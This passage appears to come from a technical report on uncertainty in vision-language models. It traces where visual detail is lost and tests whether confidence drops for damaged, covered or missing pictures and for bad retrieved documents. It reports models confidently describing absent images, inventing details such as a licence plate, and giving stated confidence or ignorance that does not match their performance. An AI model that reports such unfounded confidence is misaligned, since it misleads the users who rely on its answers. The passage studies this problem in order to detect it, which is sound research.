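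Some evidence points to the encoder. Tong and colleagues sorted their questions into nine visual patterns and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, tended to be weak on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This doesn't prove that they inherited the weakness, since some patterns may be hard for any model. Larger CLIP-type models improved on only two of the nine patterns, one of them color and appearance. On text in images, which matters most for receipts, none of the ten models they tested matched more than 27% of the pairs, though there were only 15 pairs per pattern. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes later experiments on variants of LLaVA. Other training objectives for the encoder, and position codes that keep the image's two dimensions, improved spatial reasoning without fully solving it, as one would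 expect if the encoder caused some of the errors and the rest of the system caused others.

When the patch vectors lack a detail, the ignorance comes from the encoder, and the language model can at best learn an average error rate for similar questions. High confidence would mostly reflect how common the answer is. A probe on the language model has the same limit because, by the data-processing inequality, later processing cannot restore information that the vectors lack. The probe could learn that questions about orientation often go wrong, but it could not identify which pictures the model gets wrong.

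### What the connector changes

The connector may lose detail that the encoder keeps. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the connectors of LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, all models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The first measure is the share of a picture's neighbors, the k pictures with the most similar vectors, that stay the same after the connector. If two of three neighbors stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. For LLaVA and Idefics2, 40–60% of the neighbors changed, and for Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% did.

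A connector can change which vectors are neighbors without losing information. If it multiplied one number in every vector by ten, the neighbors would change, but dividing that number by ten would restore the original vectors. Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed nearly all the neighbors, yet in a test of finding pictures of the same bird species, the share of searches with a correct picture among the first five results rose from 11.7% before the connector to 26.4% after it. That share fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

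The second method tests more directly whether the original vectors can be recovered. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct each of the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output and measured the squared error patch by patch. They applied it to photographs taken by blind people, in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer to a question. LLaVA was less accurate when the error was high in the marked patches, but not when it was high elsewhere. Asked for the fifth number in a row of numbers in one photograph, LLaVA answered "18". The correct answer was 8, and patches showing that 8 were among the ten with the largest error.

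Reconstruction errors in any part of the picture were associated with lower accuracy for Idefics2, while Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. Li and colleagues caution that a high error may come from the reconstruction network instead of the connector. The method is therefore better at showing that detail survived than that it was lost. If the network reconstructs a patch well, the patch's detail must still be present in the connector's output, but the detail in a badly reconstructed patch may also be present and only harder to recover.

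Detail lost in the connector affects confidence in the same way as detail lost in the encoder, because the language model receives only the connector's output. But if the connector loses a digit, a probe could still read it from the encoder's vectors, though not from the language model.

### Detail that arrives but does not change the answer

To test whether a model ignores visual detail, researchers need cases where the right answer differs from the expected one. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes a familiar count, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with three legs. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B a counting question about each picture, such as how many legs the animal had. It answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave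 the same answer for the edited picture as for the ordinary one.

They then trained a probe at every layer of the language model to predict the count from the hidden state at the last position before the answer. The analysis included only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new examples. When the model wrongly answered with the familiar count, the probe gave the correct count a probability above 50% in at least one of these intermediate layers in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In roughly half of these errors or more, then, the correct count had reached the position from which the language model writes its answer. Later layers increasingly favored the familiar count.

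A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so Zhou and colleagues also intervened on the model's hidden states. While Qwen2.5-VL-3B processed the ordinary ostrich, they replaced the hidden state at one layer with the one from the edited ostrich and measured how far the output shifted toward the edited count. Replacing states in the early and middle layers had little effect. Most of the shift appeared abruptly at layer 27 of 36, in the step that combines information from different positions. Even at the last layer, the average shift was 0.301 on a logarithmic scale, which raises the odds of the edited count over the familiar one by only about 35%. They ran this intervention only on the 3B model, but correlations in the 7B model and in LLaVA-1.6 showed a similar late pattern.

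Their other experiment tested all three models on twelve benchmarks. They blurred each picture in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognizable, and counted the answers that never changed. These made up 32.2% of answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for the 7B version and 48.1% for LLaVA-1.6. On RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct.

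That last figure is less surprising than it looks, because an answer that never changes is the same one the model gave for the sharp picture, and 92.7% of those answers were correct. Some of the unchanged answers may also be justified, since a light blur leaves plenty of evidence and some questions can be answered without fine detail. The blur test shows how much of a benchmark score comes from answers that don't depend on detail. The ostrich pairs are better evidence that a model had the right answer available and gave a different one.

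Liu and colleagues compared a model's answers with answers computed from its own image vectors. The questions asked which of two pictures shares the art style of a third. For each picture, they averaged the vectors from inside the language model, then chose the option whose average was closest to the third picture's. This method was right and the model wrong on 33.3% of all questions, and the reverse happened on 6.0%. A random guess between two options would also be right on half of the model's errors, so the 33.3% overstates how much information the model left unused. Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison. The vector method scored 81.1%, while the model scored 53.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

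When measured at each layer of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the detail in the image vectors for outlining objects rose to a peak around the middle of the network and then dropped steeply. The early layers cannot add information about the picture, but they can make the existing information easier to read out.

A model can also fail to use its encoder's evidence about image quality. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) selected 83 questions where blurring the relevant part of the picture had almost no effect on the output of Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the blurred pictures from the sharp ones with 72–79% accuracy, where chance is 50%, yet blurring changed the models' top answers in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang chose the questions for this insensitivity in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the other five models behaved the same way. Detecting a blur is easier than reading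 what was under it, so the result doesn't show that the encoders held the right answers. But the expense assistant needs information about the blur in order to lower its confidence, and in this study the encoders did represent the blur.

Larger models make this kind of error less often. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, ranging from about 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, on pictures with altered colors, such as a blue banana. In the final layer, the color shown scored higher than the familiar one for 75% of pictures in Qwen2-VL-7B and 96% in the 72B version. For InternVL2, the figures were 58% in the smaller model and 87% in the larger. In most of the ten models, the hidden states encoded the altered color about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

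In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) still found signs of unused ability in the leading models of mid-2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did no better than chance at judging whether an object made of connected shapes was the same in two pictures, but they improved by 12–17 percentage points when the shapes were separate. In another task, o4-mini often stated that it could not read the labels in a grid, but it read all 20 that Berman and Deng showed it one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because a single label is easier to read than a full grid, but it suggests that a statement of ignorance can be as unreliable as a statement of confidence. Newer models have since replaced all three.

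### Estimating the share of each fault

Probes at different points can narrow down where a detail was lost:

| Probe on the encoder's vectors | Probe on the language model's image vectors | Likely fault when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The encoder dropped the detail, or it was never in the picture |
| Succeeds | Fails | The connector or an early layer of the language model dropped it |
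| Succeeds | Succeeds | The language model did not use it |

A probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure, because a probe can fail just by being too weak. But it can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by learning that bananas are usually yellow.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) took both problems into account when they estimated how common each fault is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Their probe of the image vectors inside the language model found signs of both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

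They also derived a lower bound that allows for the probe's mistakes. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence was present, n the share in which the probe found none, and s the probe's rate of finding nothing when nothing is there. The errors with no evidence and no detection are a share (1 − μ)s of all errors, and they are part of n. So n ≥ (1 − μ)s, which gives

μ ≥ 1 − n / s

Nobody can observe s directly, so Veikherman and colleagues estimated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probe then found nothing, assuming that this rate is no higher than s. The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They also supported the diagnosis with an intervention that made the language model give more weight to the part of the picture with the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence, and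 12% of the others.

These shares should not be applied to receipts. Larger CLIP-type encoders improved on only two patterns, one of which was color, while text remained among the hardest. The encoder's share of the errors could be much larger for a small digit under a fold.

When the language model receives the detail but doesn't use it, the ignorance is the language model's. In that case, high confidence in a wrong answer shows how strongly the model favors what is familiar. Zhang gives six examples in which three models each gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%, and blurring the relevant region barely changed that probability. Low confidence can reflect the picture and the model's expectation favoring different answers about equally. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the gap between the two answers in the final layer predicted whether the model followed the picture (a correlation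 of 0.847), while the strength of the visual trace barely predicted it (0.198).

This is also the fault that a probe on the language model could reveal. If the probe reads 86 from the middle layers and the model answers 36, the disagreement is a reason to check the receipt. Existing probes are not yet ready to serve as an alarm. Veikherman and colleagues' probe requires the object's location and a list of possible values, and Zhou and colleagues' covers only counts from 1 to 9. An alarm would also have to use a layer chosen in advance, without knowing the correct answer, and it would sometimes flag answers that were right.

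### Models without a separate encoder

Some newer models have no separate encoder. They cut the picture into patches, convert the pixels of each patch into a vector with little processing, and leave the rest to the language model. Removing the encoder would solve the problem of missed detail if the encoder were its only cause.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures how much such models get from a picture. It compares how well a model predicts the text accompanying a picture when given the real picture, the same picture with its patches in random order, or a plain gray image. It scores the predictions by their *loss*, the average of −ln p over the correct tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. The *layout information* is the rise in loss from the real picture to the shuffled one. This includes any text the model reads in the picture, since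 shuffling a receipt, for example, puts its digits out of order.

Small models with 323 million parameters were trained on the same data, with and without a pretrained encoder. On scanned documents, having the patches in the right order about doubled the typical probability of a correct token in the model with the encoder (0.70 nats of layout information) and raised it by only 7% in the model without one (0.06 nats). For digits in answers about documents, the accuracy of the model with the encoder rose from 62.4% with a gray image to 89.9% with the real picture. In the models without an encoder, the gain was at most 3.4 percentage points.

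A model can therefore receive the pixels and still extract almost nothing from them. Its predictions improved during training mostly because it became better at guessing the text. Without any picture, the model used the preceding text to rank the right digit first in 62.4% of cases, so a plausible amount on an expense claim is weak evidence that the model read the receipt.

Much larger training runs nearly closed the gap. On the same documents, the public encoder-free models Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL had 0.53–0.76 nats of layout information, compared with 0.65–0.82 for recent models with an encoder. LLaVA-1.5, which has an encoder, had only 0.19. Having an encoder therefore matters less than how the model was trained and how finely it represents the image. Within the Gemma 4 family, a model with an encoder still had 0.20 nats more than the encoder-free one at a similar number of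 image vectors, though it was also larger.

Removing the encoder changes where uncertainty is attributed more than it changes the errors. Without a frozen encoder that can drop the 8 before the language model starts, uncertainty about the digit belongs to the language model, apart from any caused by the camera and the resizing. Early layers of the single network may still discard a detail, or later ones may not use it. Ge and colleagues measured the combined effect of these two faults, so a low value does not show which one occurred. Training the encoder and language model together does not guarantee that detail survives either. Liu and colleagues found that in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose developers trained the two together, the vectors leaving the connector did worse on all six of their visual tests than those of the original encoder.

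## Whether confidence falls when the image is poor or missing

An answer about a picture is more likely to be wrong when the picture is too dark or blurred to read. If a model's confidence reflects that risk, it should fall as the picture gets worse while the question stays the same. Researchers have tested this on *vision-language models* (language models that accept pictures) by damaging the picture, covering part of it or leaving it out.

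### Damaged and partly covered pictures

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food. The models chose from four possible names for the dish in each photograph. Ferdous then repeated the questions with the photographs damaged in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and lost resolution), each at three strengths. Including the undamaged photographs, this gave 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. Ferdous measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

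The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-2B, with each kind of damage at its strongest.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Tilt | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Lost resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
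| Low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence averaged 0.87–0.90 in every condition, and its AUROC was at or near chance in most of them. Internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.82–0.99 wherever there were errors to detect, except in the darkest pictures. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence figure in only one of 15 trial attempts, so Ferdous measured only its internal confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.54–0.96.

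Both models failed on the darkest pictures, which had 15% of their original brightness plus some noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its internal confidence by 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% and its internal confidence from 94% to 84%. Neither model's internal confidence was clearly better than chance at identifying the errors.

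The test for whether a score reflects upstream ignorance compares conditions, so a score can fail it even if it ranks answers well within each condition. Low light at full strength was the only condition in which Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell far, but its internal confidence barely changed there.

The high AUROC values are also based on few errors. Qwen2-VL made one mistake on the undamaged photographs, so its AUROC of 0.92 means only that it was less confident in this mistake than in about 92% of its right answers. Across all 19 conditions it made about 143 mistakes, and more than half of them (78) were on the darkest pictures, where internal confidence was least useful.

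Ferdous recalibrated stated confidence by rescaling it with a single setting fitted to undamaged photographs. This reduced calibration error on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but increased it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756, because the rescaling raised confidence that was already high and almost constant.

Internal confidence can be almost constant too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it stayed at about 0.999 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQAv2, a widely used set of questions about photographs.

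Damage to a whole photograph affects relevant and irrelevant details alike. Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, covered only the object that the question was about, in four steps from a quarter of its area to all of it. Over 176 questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, and its typical token probability fell from about 0.73 to 0.57. Covering an equal area elsewhere lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. On average, internal confidence fell as the evidence was lost, but by less than accuracy did.

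Confidence was much less reliable for individual pictures. It rose in 43.6% of the steps that covered more of the object, and at least once in 92.0% of the sequences. A score that moved up or down at random would rise at least once in 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of four-step sequences. A small change in confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence one picture has lost. Some rises may be justified, since the cover can also hide a distracting detail.

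Muhamath also trained a small classifier to give lower scores to more heavily covered pictures. Its score rose in only 30.3% of the steps, so it followed the loss of evidence more closely than internal confidence did. But it was worse at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.77 for internal confidence.

### Pictures that the model never received

An upload can fail, or software can drop a picture before it reaches the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied this case with Phantom-0, a test of 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, license plates and circuit diagrams. Every question refers to a picture that isn't provided.

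Asadi and colleagues added no instructions to the questions, except "Answer based on the image" where a question could also make sense without a picture. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of replies that did neither, so it reflects doubt expressed in words, not token probabilities.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. When no picture was attached, they confidently described one more than 60% of the time on average. This "mirage rate" was 90–100% for most of the models when they were instructed to base statements on the visual evidence, as they are in many evaluations. The companies' chat apps detected the missing picture more often than the same models did through an API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed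 this advantage.

The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a missing newspaper as Spanish in one setting and Chinese in another. These disagreements suggest that comparing several answers could expose some mirages that look convincing on their own, though Asadi and colleagues did not measure how many.

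They also tested four models on six standard benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the questions correctly without pictures and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy.

Part of the accuracy without images comes from guessing. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so chance alone gives 25%. Without images, GPT-5.1 kept (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) ≈ 45% of its advantage over chance. Models can also infer answers from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it outscored the frontier models and the radiologists on new questions. A model's high confidence without an image can therefore be well calibrated on a benchmark like this,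 even though it doesn't depend on what the X-ray shows.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told the picture is missing, but draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had one. The experiment covered only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write down its reasons, so the change in wording may explain part of the drop.

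### What a missing picture shows about upstream errors

Phantom-0 tests missing images, so it involves no encoder error. The language model receives no image vectors, which makes its input different from the usual one, so the interface has not collapsed. The ignorance belongs to the language model, which does not use this evidence of the failure. When an encoder misreads a folded receipt, however, the language model receives a normal set of vectors and may have no way to detect the mistake. A high mirage rate is therefore a reason to distrust confidence when a component delivers nothing, but it doesn't measure how well a model detects wrong content that arrives in the usual form.

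A model can learn to recognize missing pictures and still accept wrong ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models the same 1,000 questions with each of four pictures: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. Before any extra training, the models answered as if the picture supported the question in 45.0–88.2% of the cases where it did not. GPT-5.5, which judged the replies, flagged more of them than human annotators did, so these rates are probably too high.

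The training data paired each question with every kind of picture, and the target response was a refusal unless the picture was the right one. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Picture | What the figures count | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
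| Right | Unnecessary refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages occurred with wrong pictures from the same field, which look like normal inputs. For the expense assistant, such a picture would be someone else's restaurant bill. The training partly carried over to poor pictures. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right pictures, one trained model's refusals rose from 29% to 63% of questions, although its training had included no blurred pictures. But refusing 29% of questions about sharp pictures makes a model less useful.

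Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability. They compare the best model that uses the picture with the best model that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

L(ignores picture) − L(uses picture) = I(A; V | Q)

where A is the answer, V the picture and Q the question. The right side is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If 95% of the answers to a yes/no question are "yes", ignoring the picture costs at most 0.20 nats, compared with up to 0.69 when the answers are evenly split. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so the loss is the same whatever the model would do with one.

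Increasing a model's size lowers its mirage rate somewhat. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 28.1% with 72 billion. However, Asadi and colleagues found that some newer versions had higher rates than their predecessors.

Ahmed and colleagues included the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only in a preliminary comparison of accuracy with and without pictures. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without pictures, so the comparison reveals little about its mirage rate. None of the experiments covered models released in the second half of 2026, whose mirage rates may be quite different.

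Confidence can also depend on the form of the evidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced pictures with detailed written descriptions. Accuracy fell from 88.29% to 72.30%, and the models became severely overconfident. Generating a new picture from the description partly restored both accuracy and calibration. By the data-processing inequality, the new picture cannot contain more information about the original than the description, so the improvement must come from how the models used the evidence or from the image generator's general knowledge of what such scenes look like.

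Models can also ignore a picture they did receive. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered classic optical illusions so that the right answer was reversed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 4.5%. Its accuracy also fell from 96.6% to 52.2% on matching pictures without the illusion pattern, so some of the altered details were hard to see in any case. The experiment didn't measure confidence, but it shows that a familiar answer can persist when the picture contradicts it.

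In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B for signs of mirage-like answers, which they defined as answers the model also gives, in similar words, without the picture. For each picture, they paired a mirage-like answer with an ordinary answer to a rephrased version of the same question. Simple probes on the language models' main hidden states distinguished the two with 57–75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A probe on the difference between the hidden states with and without the picture reached up to 97%, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the labels also depend on how little the response changes when the picture is removed.

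The probes found no signal in the encoder or the connector. This is only weak evidence that mirages arise in the language model, because both answers in a pair concern the same picture. An encoder that processes the picture without the question produces the same vectors for both.

### Confidence after reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which often makes them more accurate but can make internal confidence less useful. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason step by step, and a version trained to reason. They scored each confidence measure by how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are removed, on a scale where 0 is no better than random removal and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions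 about pictures.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | Score of answer probability | Score of agreement between ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

The reason is that the probability of the answer now depends on the reasoning as well as on the picture and the question. If x is the picture and question, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

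P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Internal confidence is usually computed from a single run, and it measures only how probable the answer is given the reasoning already written. Suppose the expense assistant's reasoning contains "the total is 36" in half of its runs and "the total is 86" in the other half, and the model then assigns 99% probability to whichever total it wrote. Internal confidence is 99% in every run, although the probability of 36 across runs is about 50%. Agreement between samples estimates the probability across runs, so it can still detect the uncertainty about the total.

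The written reasoning acts like an artifact, because the sentence "the total is 36" is the same whether the digit was clear or almost a coin toss. But the model, unlike a separate downstream component, still has the image's vectors and could use them again.

Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 answers from OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires general knowledge as well as the picture. They hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated that answer's probability. The measure's score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The experiment shows that internal confidence follows the reasoning, but it doesn't show how confidence would respond to blur, because the pictures never changed.

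These findings limit how far Ferdous's positive result for internal confidence generalizes. Ferdous's models named a dish in a few words, without reasoning, and most of the pictures were still easy to recognize. Internal confidence is a reasonable choice for short, direct answers about readable pictures. For models that reason first, agreement between samples is usually better, though it requires several runs. But agreement got worse with reasoning when Qwen3-VL-8B had to name cat and dog breeds, and it can miss errors caused by detail the encoder dropped.

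Stated confidence has the opposite weakness. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and compared how confident the model then said it was in its visual reading. In about 64–73% of cases, the distribution of these scores hardly changed. The share was 70–79% for a version trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026) to give separate confidence scores for vision and reasoning.

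How much the model draws on the picture as it reasons may be another warning sign. A model's *attention* weights determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) measured these weights in three reasoning models with up to about 8 billion parameters, on 900 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant part of the picture. Attention to the marked parts fell by more than half between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer, for every model and benchmark.

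Some of this decline is automatic, because the attention weights add up to one and every new word takes a share. In the two Qwen models, the remaining attention on the picture was even more concentrated on the marked parts. Falling attention alone therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using the evidence.

The entropy of the whole response, including the reasoning, was the best general warning sign and was higher for wrong answers on all three benchmarks. But entropy alone does not show whether a confident answer still depends on the picture. In one example, GLM-4.6V-Flash answered similar questions about two maps, one altered to mislead it. Confidence calculated from entropy was 87.2% for the wrong answer and 90.2% for the right one, but the model's attention to the picture dropped during the reasoning only for the wrong answer.

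Raghu and Pandev tested whether attention could catch such errors more generally. Their monitor accepted the answers with the lowest entropy, then rejected the 5% of these with the least attention to the picture and accepted others to keep the total at 90% of all answers. On MMMU-Pro this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by up to 1.9 percentage points. On MathVista the error rate rose by about as much, perhaps because a model can read the numbers from a diagram early and then calculate without attending to it again. In 18 tests they fitted the monitor on one benchmark and applied it to another, and the attention check helped in 6 and hurt in 12.

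When handling an expense claim, the assistant needs the photograph to read the amount but not to convert francs into dollars, so low attention to the photograph during the conversion would not be a concern.

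## Whether confidence falls when retrieved documents are wrong

A retriever passes on text, which the language model can compare with the question. What this comparison can reveal depends on what is wrong with the documents. Suppose the expense assistant needs the company's dinner limit of 60 dollars, and instead of the current policy the retriever fetches one of these:

- an *irrelevant document*, such as the rules for parking;
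- a relevant document with a *missing answer*, such as instructions for submitting dinner receipts that mention no limit;
- a *false document*, such as an undated copy of last year's policy, with a limit of 40 dollars.

The model could tell from their subject that the parking rules are irrelevant. The instructions contain the right words, so the model would have to read them more closely to see that they don't state the limit. Last year's policy reads just as the current one would if the limit were 40 dollars, so the model can detect the error only with other evidence, such as a second document or a fact from its training.

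The retriever's score would not help with the old policy. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, points out that a misleading passage ranks as highly as a truthful one because retrievers score only relevance. The receipt reader could at least report a near-tie between a 3 and an 8, but the retriever may give the old policy a high score, with no uncertainty to pass on.

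### Irrelevant documents can lower uncertainty

In 2025, Soudani and colleagues measured how documents of different quality change a model's uncertainty. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama2-chat and Mistral-7B, and about 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and PopQA (facts about mostly obscure people and things).

The documents came from three retrievers. BM25 matches keywords, Contriever compares vectors of the query and the document, and the third reorders BM25's results with another model. For comparison, the models also received the correct document or one picked at random.

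The table below shows two of the seven uncertainty scores, predictive entropy and the *degree-matrix score*. For the degree-matrix score, the model answers ten times, a language-inference model rates the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1, and the score is one minus the average similarity. The score is close to 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing.

| Document in the prompt (PopQA) | Llama2-chat, predictive entropy | Llama2-chat, degree-matrix score | Mistral, predictive entropy | Mistral, degree-matrix score |
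|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| Random | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| From BM25 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| From Contriever | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| From BM25, reordered | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Correct | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Even a random document usually made both models more certain than no document did. Average uncertainty fell in 36 of 42 comparisons across the two models, three collections and seven uncertainty scores. All six exceptions were on TriviaQA, where, for example, Llama2-chat's predictive entropy rose from 1.14 to 1.42.

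Comparing only the rows with documents shows whether a score reflects the retriever's errors. Predictive entropy does on PopQA, since it falls steadily as the documents improve. Mistral's degree-matrix score does not, because it is almost as low with a random document as with the correct one, and the ten answers match in both cases.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the drop from no document to a random one. Only the prompts with a document included a length limit, an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens. Short answers can vary less, so the instruction alone could lower some of the scores. It cannot explain the differences between documents, because all of those prompts had the same limit.

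### Five axioms

Soudani and colleagues also set out *axioms* for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document. Their example is a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford. The last column gives Llama2-chat's average degree-matrix score on PopQA before and after it received a document. BM25 retrieved the document for the first four axioms, and for the fifth it was chosen at random.

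| Axiom | Example | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | The answer stays "Old Trafford", and the document supports it | Fall | 0.220 → 0.048 |
| Negatively consistent | The answer stays "Wembley", and the document contradicts it | Rise | 0.286 → 0.101 |
| Positively changed | The answer changes from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford", as the document states | Fall | 0.547 → 0.044 |
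| Negatively changed | The answer changes from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", against the document | Rise | 0.320 → 0.128 |
| Neutrally consistent | The answer stays the same, and the document is about something else | Stay about the same | 0.256 → 0.309 |

Uncertainty fell in all four cases with a BM25 document, including the two where it should have risen. The small rise in the last row is not statistically significant. The researchers sorted answers into these cases by comparing each one with the known correct answer, without checking what the document stated, so some of the "contradicting" documents may only have lacked the answer. But the pattern also appeared with the correct document in the prompt. When Llama2-chat switched from a right answer to a wrong one despite that document, its uncertainty score fell from 0.463 to 0.140.

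No uncertainty score satisfied every axiom in every collection. There were partial successes on TriviaQA, where Llama2-chat's predictive entropy rose from 0.95 to 1.33 when its answer changed from right to wrong after it was given a document retrieved by BM25.

When the model changed its answer, the score averaged 0.128 for wrong answers and 0.044 for right ones, so a threshold between them would still catch some mistakes. A threshold chosen without documents would catch few, because both averages are far below 0.220, the model's score for correct, unchanged answers before it saw any document.

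The last row of the axiom table shows that a random document slightly raised most uncertainty scores on questions where Llama2-chat kept its answer. On PopQA, predictive entropy for these questions rose from 0.897 to 0.909, while the average over all questions fell from 1.29 to 1.11. The fall must therefore come from questions where the answer changed. On those questions, the model's answers varied less after the random document was added.

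### Correcting uncertainty for the document's support

The axioms suggest a correction. Let r₁ be the answer without the document c, r₂ the answer with it, and U the original uncertainty of r₂. Soudani and colleagues multiply U by a factor that depends on how well the answers agree with each other and with the document:

U_corrected = (k₄ − α) × U

α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(c, r₁) + k₃ × R(c, r₂)

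E is the similarity of the two answers, and R is how well the document supports an answer, both from 0 to 1. The most successful version calculates R with MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a document, and sets k₁ to k₄ at 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. These weights give the following factors in the clearest cases:

| Answer with the document | α | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and supported | 1.00 | 0.20 |
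| Changed, and only the new answer is supported | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Unchanged and unsupported | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Changed, and only the old answer is supported | 0.05 | 1.15 |

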